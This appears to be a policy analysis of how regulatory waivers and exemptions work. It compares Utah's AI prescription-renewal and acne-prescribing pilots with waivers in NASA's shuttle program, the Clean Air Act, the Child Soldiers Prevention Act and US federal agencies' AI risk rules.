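Doctronic's doctors reviewed the first five months of renewals, and the results came out in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and that the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97 percent of the time.

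Of 100 typical requests, the AI would recommend renewing 72. The first doctor would approve about 66 of these and question six or seven, and in about two cases neither doctor would approve the renewal. The AI would hold back the other 28 requests. Doctors would agree with it on about 19 and consider it too cautious on the remaining nine.

The company's method biased the 97 percent figure upward. A second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the rate of agreement but never lower it. A fairer test would also send a random sample of approved cases to a second doctor, without revealing what the AI or the first doctor had decided.

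The 91 percent rate would have fallen well short of the target Utah set for Legion Health, which needs more than 98 percent agreement before its system can send renewals without prior approval, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The two companies may count agreement differently, and Legion's shorter list of drugs should make its task easier. But a target agreed in advance makes it harder for a company or the state to decide afterward that the results were good enough, whatever they were.

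Slides from the State of Utah offer a more useful comparison. They describe doctors agreeing with the AI as often as with each other. When two doctors differ over the same patient, the AI cannot match both. But an agreement rate counts a trivial dispute the same as a dangerous mistake. Legion could meet its 99 percent target with ten disagreements in 1,000 cases, even if one of them involved a fatal drug interaction.

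Utah tried to address this by having Doctronic rate the risk in each disagreement. After about three months, the worst rating was "minor-to-moderate", and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to abuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely.

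The clean safety record is weak evidence of how safely the AI would act alone, because a doctor had approved every prescription. It also covers few people. If 250 patients went through the first phase unharmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2 percent, since even at that rate about one such trial in 20 would record no harm. Doctronic has to report bad outcomes only if it learns of them, and a patient who ends up in the hospital may never tell the company. Checking hospital records, with patients' consent, would catch more of these cases.

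The state had no robust evidence of benefits at that stage either. It had heard that people liked renewing prescriptions at any hour and in several languages, but had left most measurements of health outcomes to later phases. To decide whether to change the licensing rule, legislators would need to know whether patients took their medicine more reliably and whether more or fewer of them became ill, and agreement between an AI and a doctor does not measure either.

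### The medical board's objections

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic trial immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service was running, although Doctronic's application had promised to share the results with them. They argued that renewing a prescription is a medical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps. A patient who keeps renewing without a proper assessment could spend years on the wrong treatment.

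The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the AI had to ask about the same matters a doctor would. They also stressed that the state could cancel the trial at any time, and invited the board to help review the data.

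This was a reasonable answer to the call for an immediate halt, since stopping the trial in its first phase would have prevented little harm. It was less convincing about the stage the trial is meant to reach, when no doctor sees most renewals beforehand, because the board's objection applies mainly to that stage.

According to TechRepublic, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a 2026 analysis in JAMA Health Forum, found meaningful safeguards but limited evidence from before the launch and open questions about who is accountable. Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which its two founders helped write. The AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2 percent of them. But treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for years.

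The dispute led to changes. The office and the board set up a joint working group. In May, the Utah office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the AI should need access to a patient's existing health records, using the information doctors usually have when they renew a prescription as the comparison. This standard is fair because a busy doctor may also approve a renewal after a glance at the file. The state's slides later listed stricter requirements on health records and continuity of care, outside checks on the company's data, and clearer terms on liability.

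Utah also removed flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, from the list. It changed the test for leaving the first phase so that 250 prescriptions in one group of drugs no longer count as evidence about another. Without that change, the AI could have qualified to handle blood thinner prescriptions on its own based on its record with allergy tablets.

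### More exemptions, but no new rule

These are signs of learning, but nearly all of it has been used to improve the trial itself. The general rule on who may renew a prescription has not changed, and companies without an agreement still have to follow it. Keeping the rule would be right if there is too little evidence to support a new one, as was the case in spring 2026. The danger is that the state keeps adding exemptions while it waits for more evidence.

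Utah has already moved from prescription renewals to a harder task, issuing first prescriptions. In September 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI prescribes acne creams to new patients, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The pilot started four months after Doctronic's early results, which all came from renewals that a doctor had approved in advance. Utah therefore had little evidence of how an AI would perform without that check when it agreed to let another AI diagnose patients.

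The limits on Nolla's system reduce the risk. It can choose only from preapproved creams and gels for adults with mild or moderate acne, and it must turn away anyone who is pregnant. A mistake would usually do less harm than one involving a heart drug. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which a doctor would again approve every prescription. The pilot ends in October 2027.

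Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the federal questions remained open, including whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review. Utah has approved two more pilots, one from August AI for renewals and one from Expect Fitness for pelvic floor therapy. It now requires outside evaluators to vet new applicants' clinical plans and technology.

Doctronic's agreement allows one extension of up to a year, though the office's general policy allows two. Either way, the state can continue the experiment without the legislature reconsidering the licensing rule. Legislators could require the office, at each pilot's final deadline, to recommend either a general rule or an end to the practice, and to publish the evidence for its choice. That would prevent the pilots from becoming a permanent system of exemptions.

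### Assigning rules at random

The most direct way to learn what a rule does is to apply it to some people or companies at random and not to others. Utah could do this with prescription renewals by inviting volunteers, using a lottery to give half of them immediate access to the AI, and having the rest renew through a doctor for six months. Because the lottery would decide who was in each group, any large difference in missed doses or hospital visits would probably be due to the AI.

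The trial would have to be much bigger than the present one. Suppose that 2 percent of patients who renew through a doctor have a drug-related hospital visit within six months. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 3 percent, researchers would need about 3,800 patients in each group. For a rarer harm that rose from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, they would need about 235,000 in each.

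Random assignment is much less suited to the disasters that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent. Imagine a trial with ten developers, five of which must test their models for dangerous abilities. Suppose this duty halves a developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which would be an excellent result. There would still be about a 69 percent chance of no catastrophe in either group after five years, in which case the trial would not show whether the duty prevents catastrophes. If exactly one occurred, there would be a one-in-three chance that a tested developer had caused it, which would make the duty look harmful.

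Such a trial would also be hard to defend because an untested model could cause a catastrophe that hurts people who, unlike patients in a drug trial, never consented to the risk. The groups would not stay separate either, since developers in the untested group could copy safeguards from the tested group or rush to release their models first.

Regulators could still assign some details at random without leaving any developer untested. Every developer might have to pass a basic test, while a lottery decided whether each was audited every six months or once a year. Researchers could then compare how many dangerous flaws the auditors found and how quickly the companies fixed them. These measures are useful only if finding and fixing such flaws makes a catastrophe less likely, which the trial could not prove.

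A lottery works better for common harms, especially when a government cannot apply a new duty to everyone at once. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems for all employers. It could instead have chosen a small group of employers at random to start on the original date, with extra help from regulators. Some job applicants would have had the protection sooner, and by December 2027 the EU would have had 16 months of evidence on whether the rules reduced discrimination in hiring and what they cost.

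## How waivers from safety and welfare rules have been used outside AI policy

Utah relaxes rules partly to find out whether it still needs them. Most waivers are simply meant to allow something that a rule would stop. NASA waived a constraint on launching the space shuttle, President Trump excused about 200 industrial plants from new air pollution rules, and successive presidents let military aid reach governments linked to the use of child soldiers.

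| | Shuttle booster seals | Clean Air Act exemptions | Child Soldiers Prevention Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants the waiver | The booster project manager | The president | The president; since August 2025, the secretary of state |
| Test | An engineering case that the seals would hold | Technology is not available, and the exemption serves national security | The waiver is in the national interest, and the country is taking steps against the practice |
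| Number granted | Six launches in a row | 202 plants by October 2026 | At least 160, covering about 97% of the aid and arms sales |
| Known refusals | None in that series | Few | Often countries with little aid planned |
| Length | One launch | Two years, with a possible extension | One fiscal year |
| What is published | Nothing at the time; even senior managers did not know | Names of exempted plants, but not of everyone who asked | Listed countries, waivers and some of the amounts |
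| What followed | The Challenger accident | A rollback of the coal plant rule and efforts to weaken others | Reforms in a few countries; most stay on the list for years |

### The space shuttle's launch constraint

Each shuttle launched with two booster rockets, whose joints were sealed by pairs of rubber O-rings. The second ring was meant to stop any hot gas that got past the first. After a flight in 1985, engineers found erosion on the second ring in a nozzle joint, meaning the first ring had failed. That July, NASA placed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying with an unresolved problem, on an upcoming mission and all later ones.

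Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived the launch constraint for six flights in a row, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. On the next flight, in January 1986, Challenger was destroyed and all seven people on board died.

The waivers had written reasons. At a hearing, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident went through the problem report for the seals. For the first flight waived, the report cited a pressure test that confirmed the position of the second ring and small-scale tests in which rings had survived erosion. Later entries lifted the launch constraint for five more flights. Someone had written by hand on the last page that the project manager could lift it.

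These were arguments that a damaged seal would hold. They did not explain why the first ring had failed, and each safe landing made that question seem less urgent. Managers could treat one safe flight under a waiver as a sign that the risk was tolerable, and after six such flights the record looked strong.

The six successful shuttle flights under waivers were much weaker evidence of safety than they looked. If each launch had a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster, six in a row would still succeed about 53 percent of the time. The flights also gave managers little information about conditions that none of the six had encountered, such as the unusual cold on the morning of Challenger's launch.

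The seal that failed on Challenger was in a different joint from the one that had led to the constraint, so enforcing the constraint would have helped mainly by grounding the shuttles while engineers studied the seals. The managers above Mulloy, at the top two levels of the shuttle program, could not insist on this because they did not know about the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers when they reviewed the launch.

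When the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA's shuttle program had 1,672 waivers for accepted flaws in critical systems, twice as many as at the time of the Challenger accident in 1986, according to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*. A member of the board investigating the accident told Time that this was "a pretty deep stack", but that many of the waivers were legitimate and every launch would have some.

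A long list of waivers can hide the few that matter. A manager who spent ten minutes on each of the 1,672 waivers would need about seven working weeks to review them all. People are also less likely to reopen old decisions if the machine seems to work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticized a widespread belief that the shuttle was comparable to ordinary aircraft, and suggested that the shuttle program's skilled staff had encouraged it by making spaceflight look easy.

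The board recommended transferring the power to grant waivers from the shuttle's managers to an independent group. NASA also cut the number of waivers, hoping the rest would keep managers focused on real problems. The lower number is encouraging, but it does not show whether NASA fixed dangerous flaws or mostly cleared away trivial ones.

An AI developer could repeat Mulloy's mistake. If a regulator excuses a company from a test for dangerous abilities and the company releases six models without an accident, it will probably cite those releases when it asks for a seventh waiver. But the seventh model may have dangerous abilities that the first six lacked, which the test is meant to detect.

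### Clean air exemptions by email

The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on toxic pollution as control equipment improves. In 2024 the agency finished tougher rules for several industries. One concern was ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilize medical devices. *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026) reports that EPA researchers had found the gas to be 30 to 60 times as carcinogenic as they previously thought.

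The act lets the president exempt a plant from such rules if the technology needed to comply is "not available" and the exemption is in the national security interests of the United States. Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026) points out that no president had used this power before 2025. The article is by a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group suing over the exemptions.

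In March 2025 the EPA invited companies to email requests for exemptions by the end of the month. ProPublica's *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation’s Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (2026) draws on at least 3,000 pages of these emails. One came from a Pennsylvania power plant that burns coal waste and uses much of its electricity to mine bitcoin. Its manager argued that low compliance costs were important for national security, and the president approved the request 11 days later.

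The EPA says it only forwarded the emails to the White House. EPA scientists had no part in the decisions, and the public had no chance to comment. The president announced the exemptions in proclamations that contained basic mistakes. One appears to place a Louisiana plant in Alabama and to exempt an Alabama plant that may not exist.

By October 2026 the president had exempted 202 plants in 39 states and Puerto Rico, including about a third of the country's coal-fired power plants and nearly half of its commercial sterilizers. NRDC's *A Free Pass to Polluters* found that the exemptions covered every plant in two industries, taconite iron ore processing and coke ovens. Used this widely, a power to excuse individual plants had come close to what Barron and Rakoff call "big waiver".

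The White House argues that the 2024 rules required technology that did not exist and would have closed plants the country needs. This argument deserves consideration for sterilizers, because hospitals depend on sterile instruments. A White House spokesperson quoted by Truthout warned that closures would seriously disrupt the supply of medical equipment.

The claim that the technology was unavailable is harder to accept. Several utilities had said publicly that they were already installing the controls. According to Just Security, some coal plants and sterilizers had reported emissions low enough to meet the new limits. Some of the waived duties, such as regular checks for leaks, need little new technology.

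The coke oven exemptions also contradicted the government's own findings. In October 2025 the EPA concluded that these plants would not face "significant immediate compliance challenges". Six weeks later the president determined that the technology to meet the same standards did not exist "in a commercially viable form" (quoted in a complaint published by Earthjustice, 2025).

The phrase "commercially viable" makes cost relevant, and cost was many companies' real concern. Freeport-McMoRan, which owns a copper smelter in Arizona, argued that the new rule would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and reduce emissions very little. If so, that would be a good reason to amend the rule. But the EPA had expected the rule to cut smelters' emissions of toxic metals, mainly lead and arsenic, by nearly half. It had spent almost two and a half years revising its draft, with comments from companies,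 residents and Native American governments. Freeport-McMoRan needed only an email and the president's signature to exempt its smelter from the rule.

### What followed the clean air exemptions

It is too early to measure the harm from the exemptions. In April 2026 an exempted sterilizer near Richmond, Virginia, leaked 580 pounds of ethylene oxide, more than the 400 pounds its permit allows in a year. The exemption may have made no difference, since a faulty valve caused the leak and the new duty to monitor the gas at the property line did not start until 2027. NRDC blames the exemptions for a rise in coal plant pollution in 2025. The new rules were due to take effect in 2026 and 2027, so the exemptions could have caused that rise only if plants relaxed their efforts in advance.

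The effect on the rules is clearer. In February 2026 the administration rolled back the updated limits for coal plants, which in effect made those exemptions permanent. Lipton and Joselow report that officials who had lobbied for the regulated industries joined the EPA and began weakening other rules while the exemptions were in place.

The EPA had learned almost nothing from the exemptions before its rollback, though the rollback looks like the kind of revision that ACUS recommends after many similar waivers. Companies had not shown that they had tried and failed to comply. The exemptions also covered duties to monitor pollution, and monitoring could have shown whether the limits were too strict.

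Community and environmental groups have filed five lawsuits. The government argues that the groups have no standing to sue, and that courts cannot question the president's finding that the two conditions are met. If the courts agree, the conditions will restrain only a president who chooses to respect them. In *Defendants’ Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed in the case on chemical plants, the Justice Department argues for dismissal and also asks the court to rule for the government without a trial.

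The courts have moved more slowly than the administration. The chemical plant case began in October 2025, according to NRDC's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Trump*, and the two sides were still filing arguments the following spring. The judge in the coal case put it on hold in September 2025, according to NRDC's *Air Alliance Houston et al. v. Donald Trump et al*, and the administration rolled back the coal rule five months later. Meanwhile, the president kept granting exemptions, including another group in July that Environmental Integrity Project's *Trump Administration Hands Out Unlawful Air Pollution Exemptions to More Petrochemical Facilities* (2026) opposes.

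In April 2026 Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would require Congress to consent to each exemption. At present an exemption stands unless a court or Congress stops it.

### Military aid and child soldiers

Under the Child Soldiers Prevention Act of 2008, the State Department publishes an annual list of countries whose security forces or government-supported armed groups recruit or use children. To give those governments a reason to stop, the act bars the US government from providing them with certain kinds of military aid and arms sales for the next fiscal year.

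The president can waive the ban for a country if doing so is in the national interest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Soldiers Prevention Act* (2023), the president must also certify that the country's government is taking "effective and continuing steps" to address the problem. Administrations have justified waivers as necessary to fight terrorism or make foreign armies more professional.

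The Stimson Center's *Data and Trends* estimates that waivers have let through more than $7 billion in aid and arms sales over 14 years, or about 97 percent of what the act could have blocked. In *Waiving Away the Problem*, Fletcher and Stohl put the share at about 94 percent under President Obama, 97 percent in Trump's first term and 99 percent in the part of Biden's term they could measure. These figures are approximate because the Stimson Center (2026) had to piece them together from budget documents and sales records.

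The share of listed countries that receive waivers can understate how readily the government grants them, because countries without a waiver are often those for which the United States had planned little or no aid. In September 2023 President Biden issued waivers for 8 of the 17 countries on the list. By April 2023, waivers had released more than $57 million to four of the countries on the previous list, and no aid was planned for the other eight.

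A ban that presidents nearly always waive gives foreign governments little reason to change. If a government expecting $50 million assumed that the average share, 97 percent, would be waived, it would expect to lose only $1.5 million by keeping children in its army.

The best evidence that a credible threat to withhold aid can work comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2011 the Obama administration withheld some military financing from Congo, the first cut under the act. Human Rights Watch (2012) puts the amount at $2.7 million and says the United Nations had tried for years to get Congo to agree to stop using child soldiers. In 2012 the administration announced that it would again withhold part of the aid, and Congo signed a UN plan within five days. In 2014 the UN documented only two cases of recruitment by government forces, according to Human Rights Watch (2015).

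The threat was probably only part of the reason Congo signed. Talks had gone on for years, and five days is a short time to settle them, so Congo may already have been close to signing. The UN was also applying pressure. Withholding the money was less of a sacrifice for Washington than it seemed. Mother Jones' *Obama* (2011) gives a lower figure for the 2011 cut, about $1.3 million, and notes that a law against human trafficking prohibited that financing anyway. Some Congolese officers went on supporting armed groups that used large numbers of children.

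In 2013 the United States refused a waiver to Rwanda, which backed M23, a rebel group in Congo that forcibly recruited children. M23 surrendered within weeks, but it had just faced a crushing military offensive, so the refusal may not have caused the surrender. Congo Research Group's *The US blocks military aid to Rwanda* estimated that the refusal would affect only about $500,000 in training and called the move symbolic.

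Chad received a waiver but still signed a UN plan in 2011, a year after it first appeared on the list. Being listed may have embarrassed its government into acting. But rights groups quoted by Common Dreams (2011) had seen no progress by that April in any of the first four countries to receive waivers, and activists doubted that Chad's plan was a serious effort.

Some governments never needed a waiver because the State Department left them off the list. It kept Afghanistan off until 2019 by arguing that the forces responsible fell outside the law. Congress then widened the definition to include police and other security forces. Saudi Arabia has never been listed, although reports described children as young as 14 fighting in its war in Yemen. State Department officials pushed to list it in 2019, but Secretary of State Mike Pompeo overruled them. The 97 percent figure does not account for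 these omissions, so the act has probably restrained even less aid than that figure suggests.

In August 2025 President Trump gave the waiver decision to the secretary of state through the White House's *Delegation of Authority Under Section 404(c) of the Child Soldiers Prevention Act* (2025). That year's list was due by the end of June, but the State Department published it the following February, according to the Stimson Center's *CSPA Implementation Tracker*. The waivers were due by the end of September but appeared in the Federal Register (2026) in March, five months into the fiscal year they covered. Ethiopia and Libya received full waivers, and Congo, Somalia, Syria and Yemen received partial ones.

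### Learning and erosion

In all three systems, the person deciding on the waiver had something to lose by refusing it. Mulloy was responsible for boosters that had to fly, and a secretary of state needs the cooperation of foreign governments. Federal agencies that waive AI risk rules for their own systems have the same conflict of interest. An independent body could refuse more easily, although it might refuse too often if it were blamed for accidents and got no credit for successful launches.

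Short terms did little to keep waivers from weakening the rules. A shuttle waiver covered a single flight and a child soldiers waiver covers a single year, but officials renewed both repeatedly. A time limit is more useful if each renewal requires something new. NASA could have refused a second waiver until engineers explained why the first O-ring had failed, and a president could refuse to renew a country's waiver until the country released a certain number of child soldiers.

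Publishing waivers also has only a limited effect. The child soldiers system is by far the most open of the three, yet presidents waived nearly all of the ban. Openness let outside groups calculate the 97 percent figure and press Congress to close the loophole for Afghanistan, but it had less effect on the waivers themselves because the president could ignore criticism with few consequences. The shuttle waivers might have turned out differently if the two levels of management above Mulloy had known about them, because those managers could have stopped the launch.

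Partial waivers seem more promising. The United States let Congo keep its military training but withheld some of its financing, so Congo still had something to gain by signing the UN plan. Fletcher and Stohl warn that a government may accept a small loss and carry on as before. An AI regulator could likewise excuse a hospital from one test that does not suit its software, set a date for a better test, and still require the hospital to report errors.

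Legal conditions on a waiver limit its use only to the extent that someone checks whether they are met. The Clean Air Act's written test is demanding, and a company would often have failed it if it had to prove to an engineer that no suitable equipment existed. But the test restrained almost no one once the president could declare the condition met without giving evidence.

### Requests that leave no trace

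These cases are well known partly because they went badly. Two fatal accidents led to public investigations of NASA's waivers, but commissions rarely study waivers that save money and hurt no one. The three systems therefore illustrate how waivers fail but are a poor guide to how often they do.

Refused requests are even harder to study. The government has not named all the companies that asked for clean air exemptions, and Bloomberg Law reports that the Center for Biological Diversity sued the EPA to get their names. As of May 2026, the administration had published no decisions for makers of rubber tires, iron and steel, or lime, whose rules cover about 55 plants. More than half of the country's sterilizers have no exemption, but outsiders cannot tell whether they were refused, never asked, or already met the new limits.

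The biggest uncertainty may be the aid that officials never put in the budget because they expect the Child Soldiers Prevention Act to block it. Suppose officials plan $100 million in aid and presidents waive the ban for $97 million of it. The act appears to have stopped 3 percent. If it also discouraged officials from planning another $50 million, it stopped $53 million out of $150 million, or about 35 percent. Nobody knows how much aid the act discourages, so the 97 percent is good evidence about how presidents use waivers but weaker evidence about the law's effect.

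A regulator could publish every request for a waiver from an AI safety rule, including those it refuses and those that companies withdraw. This record would still omit developers that ran a required test without requesting a waiver because they expected a refusal.

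## How US federal agencies have used waivers from AI risk rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, requires US federal agencies to take certain precautions with their riskier AI systems. Each agency can waive these precautions for itself, but by April 2026 agencies had disclosed almost no waivers, compared with the space shuttle program's 1,672. The low count doesn't necessarily mean that agencies are taking the precautions, because an agency can also avoid them by deciding that a system is not risky enough for the rules to apply, which takes less work than a waiver.

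### What the rules require

The Biden administration issued the first version in March 2024 as OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace it to a decade of work by civil rights groups, researchers and officials on the harms of automated decisions. That work led to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House paper of 2022 with no legal force. M-24-10 turned many of its recommendations into binding instructions, some of them almost word for word. (Friedler worked on both documents.)

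In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. The new memo is about a third shorter and omits the words "equity" and "bias". It no longer requires agencies to tell people when AI has contributed to a decision against them, or to let them choose a human alternative. But Friedler and Selbst were struck by how much survived, including the central requirement that an agency take the required precautions or stop using the system.

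M-25-21 applies its precautions to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, jobs, benefits, health or safety. It lists uses that are presumed to qualify, including face recognition in law enforcement, fraud detection in government services, and hiring for federal jobs.

*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes a Department of Veterans Affairs program that uses health records to identify veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. If its predictions are a principal basis for decisions about a veteran's care, the department must test the system before using it and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team must review. Once the system is running, the department must monitor it for harm, train the staff who use it, and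 maintain human oversight. Where appropriate, veterans must have access to human review and appeal, and staff and the public must be able to give feedback.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they were taking these seven precautions. They had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. M-24-10 had set a deadline of December 1, 2024, so the new memo gave agencies that had missed it 16 more months.

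The precautions do not apply to intelligence agencies or national security systems, which have separate policies, including one on autonomous weapons. The memo creates no rights for the public, so enforcement depends mainly on OMB, auditors and the agencies themselves.

The precautions have no expiry date, though M-24-10 lasted about a year before a new administration replaced it with M-25-21. The new memo's one sunset clause applies to the council of Chief AI Officers, which helps agencies coordinate their compliance. The council will end in April 2030 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

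### How an agency waives a precaution

Each agency's Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of the precautions for a particular system. The officer must find either that following the precaution would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or that it would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first finding might be justified if taking a flood-warning system offline for more tests would leave a town without warnings during a storm. The second is looser because the memo does not define "unacceptable" or "critical", so an agency with a large backlog of cases could argue that almost any delay qualifies.

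The Chief AI Officer must make the decision to grant a waiver in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system and its setting, and cannot delegate that decision. The officer must report the waiver's scope, justification and evidence to OMB within 30 days. The officer must also keep a central record of waivers, reassess them if conditions change significantly, and certify each year that they are still valid. The officer can revoke a waiver at any time. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver with its justification, as far as the law allows, or state publicly that it has none.

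These records are better than those the shuttle program kept for senior managers, but OMB does not have to approve a waiver, and an agency can recertify one any number of times. The Chief AI Officer's job also includes promoting the use of AI, so the officer, like the manager of the shuttle boosters, has a reason to let a useful system go ahead.

The Trump administration's memo, M-25-21, uses the same waiver test, word for word, as its predecessor, M-24-10, although Langevin describes the newer standard as broader and more permissive. M-25-21 made bigger changes elsewhere, dropping the single extension of up to a year that agencies could request from OMB under M-24-10 and creating an exemption for pilot programs.

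Some agencies added their own conditions. The General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's shared technology, sends waiver requests to a board of senior leaders as well as to its Chief AI Officer. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review.

### An easier way out

Agencies can avoid the precautions without a waiver. An official can decide that a use presumed to be high-impact AI does not meet the definition, or the agency can run the system as a pilot.

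| | Waiver | Decision that a presumed use is not high-impact | Pilot exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Chief AI Officer in person | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the Chief AI Officer | The Chief AI Officer |
| What it requires | A risk assessment and one of the two grounds | Written documentation | Limited scale and duration, and a choice for participants where possible |
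| Precautions it removes | Only those it names | All seven | All seven, except where they are practicable |
| Yearly certification | Yes | No | No |

Under M-24-10, reclassifying a system took about as much effort as waiving a precaution. For either one, the Chief AI Officer had to make the decision personally, base it on a documented risk assessment, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify it every year. M-25-21 kept these conditions for waivers but relaxed them for reclassification, so exempting a system from all seven precautions by reclassifying it now takes less paperwork than waiving one of them. The memo's main text requires agencies to report reclassification decisions to OMB only on request, although a table at the end also calls for annual reports.

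Reclassification is often correct because the categories presumed high-impact are broad. A program that only checks job applications for missing pages should not need a full impact assessment. Agencies must publish a summary of each decision to take a system off the presumed list. But if a use was never on the list, an official can conclude that it is not high-impact without writing a justification.

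### What agencies disclosed at the deadline

FedScoop, a news outlet that covers government technology, reviewed the disclosures of 28 agencies in April 2026. Most agencies did not mention waivers, and a few listed them as an option but had never used one.

The Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. The waiver removed the independent review requirement for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from earlier work. But the department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so the requirement should not have applied. It is also doubtful that M-25-21 binds the laboratory directly, because the memo's definition of an agency excludes government-owned facilities that contractors operate, including defense laboratories. The memo does, however, cover AI used on an agency's behalf. The waiver is therefore a poor example of how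 officials weigh a real risk against a real need.

Other agencies dealt with the deadline differently. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified some uses. Veterans Affairs withdrew four uses and reported on 90. Several agencies, including the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, had not published an update by then.

Agencies may have used few waivers because they complied with the rules. Veterans Affairs stopped using some systems, which supports this explanation because it shows that the rule put some pressure on the agency. Before the deadline, the Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders predicted that they would need no waivers. The small agency's prediction is weak evidence, though, because that agency was still writing its waiver policy.

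Poor reporting is at least as plausible an explanation. An agency with no waivers must say so publicly, so failing to mention them doesn't show that it has none. Langevin found that the compliance plans of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration did not disclose whether either agency had any waivers. Reporting problems predate M-25-21. A 2023 study that Langevin cites could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions that the main federal AI policies required, and found that nearly half of agencies had not published their required inventories of AI uses.

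The remaining explanation is that agencies rarely needed waivers because they could reclassify systems instead. The relaxed conditions in M-25-21 make this likely, and evidence from after April supports it.

### A fraud program that was not "high-impact"

In January 2026, the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small companies, signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir, a data analysis company, for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. The SBA announced in July that it was expanding the work. In September, the agency's inspector general found that the pilot was missing from the SBA's inventory of AI uses and that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

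The inspector general thought the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact AI. Managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. They may have meant that an investigator, not the model, would decide what happened to a borrower. But M-25-21 lists fraud detection in government services among the uses it presumes are high-impact, so the agency should at least have documented why the pilot was an exception.

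The pilot exemption might have applied if the Chief AI Officer had certified the project and kept it small. But the memo sets no maximum length for a pilot, so an agency could keep calling a growing program a pilot for years.

The Small Business Administration accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses. The audit covered only this agency, which is not typical. It had published its first inventory in March, two months late, and the Government Accountability Office had also criticized its reporting in May. But the case shows why a list of waivers is not enough, because the agency's inventory listed neither the Palantir pilot nor a waiver for it.

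### Hiring and the human reviewer

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that several common uses of AI in hiring, including screening résumés and summarizing candidates, are generally not high-impact (*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, 2026). In OPM's view, even software that scores and ranks applicants can fall outside the high-impact category if an official reviews the underlying record, can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and certifies the result.

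OPM wanted to encourage agencies it thought were too cautious. Its reasoning is that if an official reads the applicant's file and reaches an independent conclusion, the official's judgment, rather than the AI's output, justifies the decision. The conditions are strict on paper. A human signature is not enough, and the agency must treat the system as high-impact if officials in practice approve the AI's answers without checking the file. Rules on veterans' preference, disability access and privacy apply either way.

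Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this part of them. Anex-Ries told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal*, 2026) that a tool can greatly affect an outcome without making the final decision. An AI summary that leaves out an applicant's best experience could keep that person from getting the job, even if a manager makes the choice. Anex-Ries also noted that many agencies had used the same reasoning in their latest inventories.

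Under OPM's test, the system stays outside the high-impact category only if the official reads the applicants' files. That is hard to reconcile with the reason agencies want the software, because most of the time it saves comes from not reading them. Suppose a job attracts 400 applicants and an official needs 15 minutes to read each file properly. Reviewing them all takes 100 hours, while spending two minutes on an AI summary of each takes about 13.

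Staff cuts make this worse. Will (2026) reports that an information technology official at the Department of Agriculture called human oversight of AI "untenable". If an agency reclassified a system because a person checks its work, that reason no longer applies once the person leaves. M-25-21 lets the Chief AI Officer revisit the decision at any time but does not require the yearly check that it requires for waivers.

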